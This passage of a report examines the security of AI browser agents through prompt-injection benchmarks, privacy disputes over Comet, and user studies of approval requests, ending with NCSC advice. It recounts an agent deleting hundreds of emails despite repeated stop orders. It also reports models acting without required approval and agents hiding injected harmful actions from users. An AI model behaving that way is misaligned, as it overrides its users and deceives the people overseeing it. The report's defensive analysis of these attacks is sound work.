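Chen and colleagues tested seven models as agents. The attacks collected from live websites, used unchanged, succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any model. When an automated attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against the least resistant. Attacks that had to change something, rather than only distort an answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5. The tests ran the models in a sandbox, so the figures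 do not measure Comet with its permission requests switched on.

### Data sent to Perplexity

The study also shows that Perplexity can keep and reuse pages its agent reads. The researchers masked personal information and replaced real names and addresses before building their benchmark, but users who assume their browsing data stays on their computers might still be surprised.

Another dispute concerns pages the user visits without involving the assistant. Kaul Sahib reports in *Comet privacy* that he switched off Comet's reporting settings, cleared his browsing data and opened his own website, then saw the browser contact a Perplexity service for search suggestions. He got this result on version 141 and again on version 149.

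Two Californian users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026 over traffic to the same service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), they allege that Comet sent the full address of every page they visited, along with device and visitor identifiers, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has tested the claims. Kaul Sahib's test partly supports the allegation that Comet contacts Perplexity during ordinary browsing, but he did not test the browsing-history setting.

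If the allegation is true, the browser's maker could learn that a user had searched for a medical condition or a lawyer, because a web address can contain the search. Neither an injection detector nor a confirmation request would protect the user from the browser's own maker.

Supermemory's *How Perplexity memory works* explains that turning memory off does not delete what Perplexity has already stored, and that Brain, a memory feature in the company's Computer product, has a separate switch. Incognito mode uses neither memory nor past searches. Supermemory reports that Perplexity never retains questions asked in this mode, while DeleteMe's *Perplexity privacy settings guide* says they expire after 24 hours. Outside accounts from 2026 do not make clear whether memory is on by default or whether the permission rules of November 2025 still apply.

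### How long the weakness lasted

In June 2026, LayerX published the test in which Comet, Atlas and four other products leaked credentials. LayerX said Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). The reason is unclear, but Perplexity might have considered the attack unrealistic or thought other safeguards covered it.

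LayerX recommended that agents ask before reading from accounts where the user is signed in. Comet's permission system was supposed to require approval before extracting data, so in this test either it did not request approval or the data leaked even though approval was given.

This came 14 months after the Trail of Bits audit. Comet could still mistake an attacker's text for legitimate instructions and hand over private data, the weakness the auditors had found before launch. The attacks differed, though, so Perplexity had not left the same bug open all that time.

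A company's test results would not normally show this history, such as whether a repair failed the next day or whether the company dismissed a later report. OpenAI's automated attacker may find some flaws before outsiders do, but the public can follow the repairs only if OpenAI publishes the details. Hired auditors found Comet's first known leak, and a competitor and an independent security firm found the later ones described here.

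The number of public findings is still a poor measure of how safe Comet is compared with other agents. Comet reached users months before several competitors, which gave researchers more time to study it and made it an obvious product to test. The BragJack flaw that Ofonagoro described also affected several of its rivals.

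## How people respond to approval requests

A confirmation request can prevent harm only if the agent asks, the request shows what matters, and the user reads it and recognises a bad action. OpenAI's confirmation recall figures measure only whether the agent asks. Anthropic has tested how people handle the requests, but in Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Most of the evidence on agents that handle email, shopping and travel comes from outside studies with a dozen to a few hundred participants.

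### An instruction to ask and a gate that enforces it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an open-source agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison quotes. It started deleting emails anyway and continued after three messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer and shut it down. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

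The public evidence is mainly Yue's own posts and screenshots, which outlets such as Fortune (2026) quoted. Her account is credible because it embarrassed her. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety*.

Yue explained that the same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, or condense earlier text to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later wrote that it had broken her rule and would not do so again. Like her instruction, that promise was only text, so it depended on the model to follow it.

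Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the case to distinguish an instruction in ordinary language from an enforced limit. When approval is enforced, the software that runs the agent's commands holds each one until the user approves it, even if the model has forgotten the rule.

According to OpenClaw's security documentation, users can require approval for every command, but commands run without it by default. The default may have been different in February, but OpenClaw evidently ran commands without Yue's approval.

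Training a model to ask for approval is more durable than telling it to ask in a chat, because an instruction can be lost when the chat is compacted. Training can still fail, as when Operator bought eggs without asking. Software can enforce a simpler rule, such as the cloud browser's default of asking before each new website.

A gate ensures only that the user is asked for approval. One command in Yue's screenshots had a note about trashing every inbox email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. If she had been asked to approve that command, she would have had to work out from a line of code which emails it would delete.

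### What the request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals that it would break the user's rule.

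The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
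| Also the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the uncertainty interval for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two displays.

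Some real approval requests leave out information the user needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a browser agent's request to submit a restaurant booking can look harmless even if the agent has typed a password reset code into the notes field.

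### Repeated requests and the 97% approval rate

People ignored repeated warnings long before AI agents existed. Among the older studies that Hossain and colleagues cite, one found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions they granted when installing phone apps. Another found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. A third found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design, so some warnings can still work despite habit.

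Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful with AI agents over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Either rate could come from careful users with a good agent or from users who no longer read the requests.

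If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad, a careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but lets about 29 of the bad requests through.

Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. It found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read some requests. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

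A test of whether people read approval requests has to include one they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with people tiring of the requests.

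The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for programmers protecting their own work, but the true figure would have to be much higher for manual approval to look reliable.

The rate could be higher or lower for consumer agents. A $500 payment is easier to understand than a line of code, and someone booking a trip may see far fewer requests than a programmer. But programmers are more likely to recognize a dangerous action in their own field.

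### Recognising a mistake

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested how people supervise Operator, a consumer agent, on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing data. Each of the 22 participants supervised Operator on eight websites and worked alone on eight others. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator and could pause it, let it continue or end the task. When Operator explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order, participants almost always checked what it was doing.

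On ten of the 16 websites, participants avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. But they were less aware of the manipulation while supervising. Several looked only at the item Operator had selected.

In an earlier test on the same websites, Operator paused to ask the user on five of them. Participants supervising an agent did worst on those five, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, compared with at least 91% on each of the other websites. These rates are rough because about 11 people supervised each website. The same five were also the hardest for people working alone. Operator had paused where it needed help, but the people it would have asked often did not know the right answer either.

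*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks, such as answering emails or choosing a job candidate, with one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% reported that something was, or might be, unusual. The share was 20.0% with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but most participants missed the attacks whichever warning they saw.

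People with more time to check an agent's work still missed many errors in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed a web-browsing agent's answers, along with its steps and screenshots. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants spent almost four minutes on each answer. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and 13 of 24 with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

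Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Some said they trusted the agent because its steps seemed reasonable, even though it had carried one out badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people supervising a coding agent, who often felt sure of their work while missing errors that produced no visible failure.

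Yan's study comes closest to everyday use of consumer agents. In it, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action and spent about eight seconds on each. They allowed 94% of the actions the task required, but also 40% of those that went beyond it.

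In that group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call to the airport. Letting the agent read private messages is harder to defend, because nothing in the task required it.

With a plain request, people rejected 45% to 60% of bad actions in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's. The tasks differed, but so did the frequency of bad actions, which made up 39% of actions in Yan's study and half of those in Hossain and colleagues'. Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Real users rarely encounter an attack, so their vigilance may be closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

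### Fewer requests, clearer requests or automatic checks

Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one, and may make them less likely to turn requests off altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, users had enabled automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are safe enough to allow without approval.

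Yan tested whether users could make that decision themselves. A second group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never act. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that was asked to approve everything.

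These users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off, and later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because users who had chosen "never" did not see the requests. This does not explain why the group stopped fewer excessive actions overall. The comparison is also less certain because Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group rather than at random.

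Requests that name the data and its recipient, as OpenAI's rules for site tools require, let users reject transfers they could not otherwise detect. They should work best when the recipient is plainly wrong, such as an unfamiliar website in the middle of a restaurant booking. They help less when the recipient is expected but should not get that particular data, as with the auditor. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the exact details still approved 43% of harmful requests and took about seven seconds longer over each decision. A user who gets dozens of requests a day may not keep spending that extra time.

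A summary also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people trust a harmful request more. They produced their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions, because a deceived agent might describe its own actions wrongly.

An automatic classifier is not subject to fatigue, even after 50 requests. In Anthropic's study, the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the check missed.

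The check did less well on harder cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in an earlier test where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy something up, for example, has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. Anthropic called the check a possible step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

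In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checking would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The 89% figure comes from coding commands, so it does not measure how well the check would catch a misdirected email.

Screening also requires a way to handle suspicious actions. In a third group in Yan's study, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. Claude Code relies less on the user because it blocks suspicious actions and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

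Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and asking the user only when the system lacks the evidence to decide. In tests without users, their monitor reduced harmful runs in which an agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the legitimate tasks agents completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor needs complete records of what the agent has done. When parts were missing and the system blocked every uncertain action, agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. Asking the user about those actions could let agents complete more of these tasks, but the user would then have to judge the cases with the least evidence.

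## How the products' safeguards compare

All the makers combine user approval, restricted access and automatic checks, but they rely on each to different degrees, and most have changed the balance since launch. OpenAI has closed Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, so this section uses ChatGPT Work to represent the company's agents in late 2026.

| Product | What needs approval | Memory | Logins and connectors | Limits on outgoing data | Published tests |
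|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Purchases, emails, deletions | Unclear | Sites the user signs in to; no connectors | Some websites blocked | Confirmation recall 92%; 23% of 31 attack scenarios worked |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Purchases, emails and similar steps | Off | Sites the user signs in to; read-only connectors | Terminal could fetch only images and selected datasets | Confirmation recall 91%; attack results for the model alone |
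| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | "Many important actions" | ChatGPT memories closed to the agent; default for browser memories unclear | Every signed-in site, unless the user chose logged-out mode | No downloads or local files; link check on addresses | No new figures at launch |
| ChatGPT Work, late 2026 | New websites by default; commitments and steps that are hard to reverse | Files carry over; dots also use memory | Signed-in sites since August; apps that can make changes | Website approvals, but an apparently open code environment | Results for the model, GPT-5.6 |
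| Lockdown Mode, 2026 | Agent mode is off | Unchanged | Many app functions blocked on personal accounts | Stored copies of web pages only | None in its announcement or help page |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | New sites, purchases, publishing, sharing personal data | Unclear | Signed-in sites; financial sites blocked | Site permissions | 11.2% of attacks worked with safeguards |
| Claude in Chrome, late 2026 | Sensitive data and permission changes; a classifier reviews other actions by default in the new side panel | Sessions saved; memory default unclear | Signed-in sites and connectors; financial sites with permission | Classifier blocks actions that do not fit the request | 0% (Opus 5) and 0.3% (Fable 5) with safeguards |
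| Gemini in Chrome's agent, January 2026 | Purchases and messages | Personal Intelligence planned | Signed-in sites | List of relevant sites; only known public addresses | Not published |
| Gemini in Chrome's agent, late 2026 | Also plans, forms and sensitive sites; the user makes the payment | Can use details the user shared before | Signed-in sites; password manager with permission | As at launch; separate read-only list unclear | Not published |
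| Comet, July 2025 | Unclear; testers saw no requests | Could search browsing history | Signed-in sites; opt-in connectors | Unclear | Not published |
| Comet, late 2026 | Clicks, forms, data extraction, logins and purchases, if the rules of November 2025 still apply | Optional; default unclear | Signed-in sites; opt-in connectors | Unclear | Results for its attack detectors |

### What changed after launch

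By late 2026, all four makers had a rule for payments. ChatGPT Work asks before committing the user to a payment, Comet is supposed to pause before a purchase, and Gemini leaves the final step to the user. Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits purchases. If a restaurant required a deposit for the group dinner, all four agents should stop, provided they recognised the deposit as a payment.

The rules for messages vary more than those for payments. Gemini and Comet are supposed to ask before sending a message. In automatic mode, Claude can apparently send an email without asking if the classifier finds that it matches the request. Whether ChatGPT asks depends partly on the setting the user has chosen for each connected app. There is a good case for making the rule for messages at least as strict as the one for payments, because an email can carry the contents of a mailbox to a stranger and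 a payment normally cannot.

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have loosened their limits on memory. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory but gave its dots access to memory fourteen months later. Google's agent now uses details the user has shared before, and Perplexity added memory of past conversations to Comet. Users can turn many of these features off, and OpenAI left Computer History off by default. But OpenAI's original concern, that a malicious page might extract memories, still applies to agents that read strangers' pages.

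Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing approval of each action with automatic screening. OpenAI has partly made this change. Its cloud browser still asks before each new website by default, but users can let a model decide instead. Google designed its agent with both approval requests and automatic screening from the start. Perplexity, by contrast, added permission requests to Comet after launch, alongside its detectors.

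Where a rule still requires approval, a model may act without it. In July 2026, Anthropic began reporting how often its models do this, and Opus 5 did so no more often than the earlier models it was compared with.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It recorded 45 facts about each agent, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the developers. Eight of these facts concerned safety and testing, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%). The share with no public information was 60% for browser agents, 44% for chat products and 66% for business software.

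Most developers published little about tests of the agent itself:

- For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests.
- For 23, they found no information about outside testing.
- Nine reported results on capability benchmarks.
- Four had a system card for the agent and not only for the underlying model: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

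A product may have been tested even if the Index has no entry for it. The Index lists no outside testing for Comet, but Trail of Bits had audited it before launch. The audit became public only in 2026, after the Index's cut-off date. Google also runs attack tests on its agent but does not publish the results.

A completed entry in the Index may also concern a risk other than data leaks. The only outside testing it lists for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is SecureBio's work on biological risks, which does not help a user judge whether the agent might leak her email.

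Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some errors may remain. For example, the Index describes Comet as working without user involvement once a task begins, although Perplexity had announced permission requests in November 2025.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, found similar gaps when it compared what model makers disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, and Google gave no figure. Anthropic also published the highest attack success rates that spring, so a buyer who avoided the worst published figure would have rejected the company that disclosed the most.

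### The same attacks on different models

Outside testers can try the same attacks on models from several companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, with support from government institutes and several of the companies whose models were tested. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

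The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools such as email. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, for the attack to succeed, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would have no reason to look for it.

Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the computer-use scenarios, which most resemble browsing, the rates for these two models were 1.1% and 16.2%. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the weak correlation between capability and resistance could easily be due to chance.

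The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A product that passes a test built from attacks on weak models may therefore still fail against attacks developed on strong ones.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. They also had only one turn to succeed, and divided their effort unevenly between models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that comparing models' rates can still help users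 choose between them. That seems reasonable for gaps as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions and has since tested newer models on it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary of the results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another company) and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%.

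Even this shared benchmark does not test every model under the same conditions. Anthropic says that Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but reached other companies' models through public services that may include extra protection. Models that participants had targeted in a competition also tend to do worse, because some of the attacks were written for them. Anthropic leaves such models out of its results to reduce this bias.

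### How much the surrounding software matters

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the software around a model affects its safety. This software, or harness, controls what the model sees of a page and turns the model's decisions into clicks. They ran six open-source harnesses with seven models on 505 attack tasks. Some tasks had a malicious user, while others had planted instructions or misleading page designs.

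Attacks succeeded in 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the harness. With GPT-4o as the model, one harness resisted 84% of attacks and another only 43%. The harness that resisted the most attacks overall completed fewer ordinary tasks than the harness with the highest completion rate, so part of what made it safer may also have made it less useful. The results exclude tasks that an agent could not complete even without an attack, so incompetence was not counted as resistance.

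In tests of two commercial tools for developers, attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time against Gemini Computer Use and 16.9% against Claude Computer Use. These tools are different from the consumer products, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome, and the Claude tool ran on Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The figures therefore do not measure how safe the consumer products are.

Some agents took unsafe actions even when the page contained no attack text. For instance, an agent choosing a course might fill in a credit card field because the form had one. A detector that looks for planted instructions would find nothing on such a page, but a confirmation request before the agent types card details could prevent the leak.

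### Why the makers' figures cannot be ranked

Published results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all for attacks in a browser, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saban's benchmark | Written by hand from descriptions in earlier research | No successes in 140 trials, which also included GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 | Repeated tries at each scenario | 1.29% of scenarios |
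| Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers, no added safeguards | 50.7% of attempts |

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) attributes the high rates in earlier research largely to attack text refined by an automated system. Much of that text is unpublished, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests. Saban also tried a simple automated attacker with five attempts per case, and it failed too. But the same two models were far more vulnerable as coding agents, where one kind of attack succeeded in all 40 trials against Sonnet 4.6. A good browser result is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if it also runs code, as ChatGPT Work does.

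Artificial attacks used in tests can also differ from those agents face online. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks of agent behaviour rely largely on such attacks. In their study, attacks collected from live websites rarely worked until an automated attacker revised them.

Reported attack success rates also depend on which safeguards testers leave on. For attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser, Anthropic reported success rates of 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with safeguards in May 2026 and about 0.08% with auto mode in July. VentureBeat reports that businesses using the model through Anthropic's developer service do not get the browser product's safeguards, so the lower figures do not apply to them.

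Testers also define success differently. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The published rate of 8.5% counts only the attempts in which it did both. Liao and colleagues' results for Operator depended on whether a confirmation request counted as a block.

An attack success rate can look much lower per attempt than per scenario. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The per-attempt rate is more relevant to a user worried about one hostile page, and the per-scenario rate is more relevant to a company assessing whether a determined attacker could get through.

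Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-message attacks on leading models with attacks spread over a conversation, and the two methods ranked the models differently. OpenAI's 0.963 score for GPT-5.5 measures resistance to known attacks through connectors, so subtracting it from one would not give a figure comparable to Anthropic's browser results.

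### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With safeguards on, 11.2% of attacks succeeded in Anthropic's first test of Claude in Chrome, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5 in its 2026 test. At those rates, the formula gives:

- 11.2% per attempt, ten attempts: 1 − 0.888¹⁰ ≈ 70%
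- 0.3% per attempt, 200 attempts: 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker would need about 400 attempts to have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The lower rate makes an attack much more work, but that may not deter an attacker who can send emails automatically.

Real attempts are not independent. If one kind of task were completely vulnerable and nine others completely safe, a random attack would succeed 10% of the time. Repeating it on a safe task would achieve nothing, however many times the attacker tried. The Gray Swan benchmark shows a milder version of this effect:

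| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overstates the risk for all three models, by almost a factor of two for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it could understate the risk from a skilled attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt. Participants in the competition kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate.

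A maker that notices hundreds of similar failed attacks can block the next one for every user. But one malicious email that works can reach thousands of mailboxes before anyone notices.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. David C, a technical director at the centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, 8 December 2025) that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data.

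David C recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model, fewer privileges, and enough logging to notice failed attacks. He writes that training and filters can make an attack harder, but that buyers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Once the agent had read a stranger's comment on a restaurant page, it would lose access to the user's mailbox, so it could not fetch the password reset code. It would also lose the right to make a booking in her name, which she would have to make herself. Because the mailbox is also full of strangers' text, a strict version of the rule would stop the agent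 even earlier. These restrictions help explain why consumer products follow the principle only in part.

The centre has since repeated the advice for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre tells organisations to give an agent the least access it needs, for the shortest time. The centre considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions. The advice called for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

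This advice is consistent with the makers' recent gains. Opus 5 resists attacks much better than Opus 4.8 did on the same benchmark, and Anthropic's safeguards stopped nearly every attack in its browser tests. Schneier accepts that blocking has improved greatly in specific cases but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

A lower success rate reduces expected harm only if the damage from each successful attack grows more slowly than the rate falls. If attacks became one-tenth as likely to succeed while the typical loss rose from $50 to $500, the expected loss would stay the same. No public figures show how the typical loss has changed, but the agents have gained access to more accounts, files and memories since 2025, so a successful attack can do more damage.

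Some of the products' controls already follow the centre's approach. Lockdown Mode limits where data can go, Chrome limits which websites its agent can use, and Anthropic's guide prohibits purchases and permanent deletions. The first two rely at least partly on ordinary software, but it is unclear how much Anthropic's ban depends on Claude following its instructions.

The centre wrote its advice for organisations, which can set permissions centrally and employ people to read logs. Someone using an agent to book dinner can do neither. They can disconnect accounts the task doesn't need or use a separate browser profile, but most of the containment has to come from the maker's default settings.
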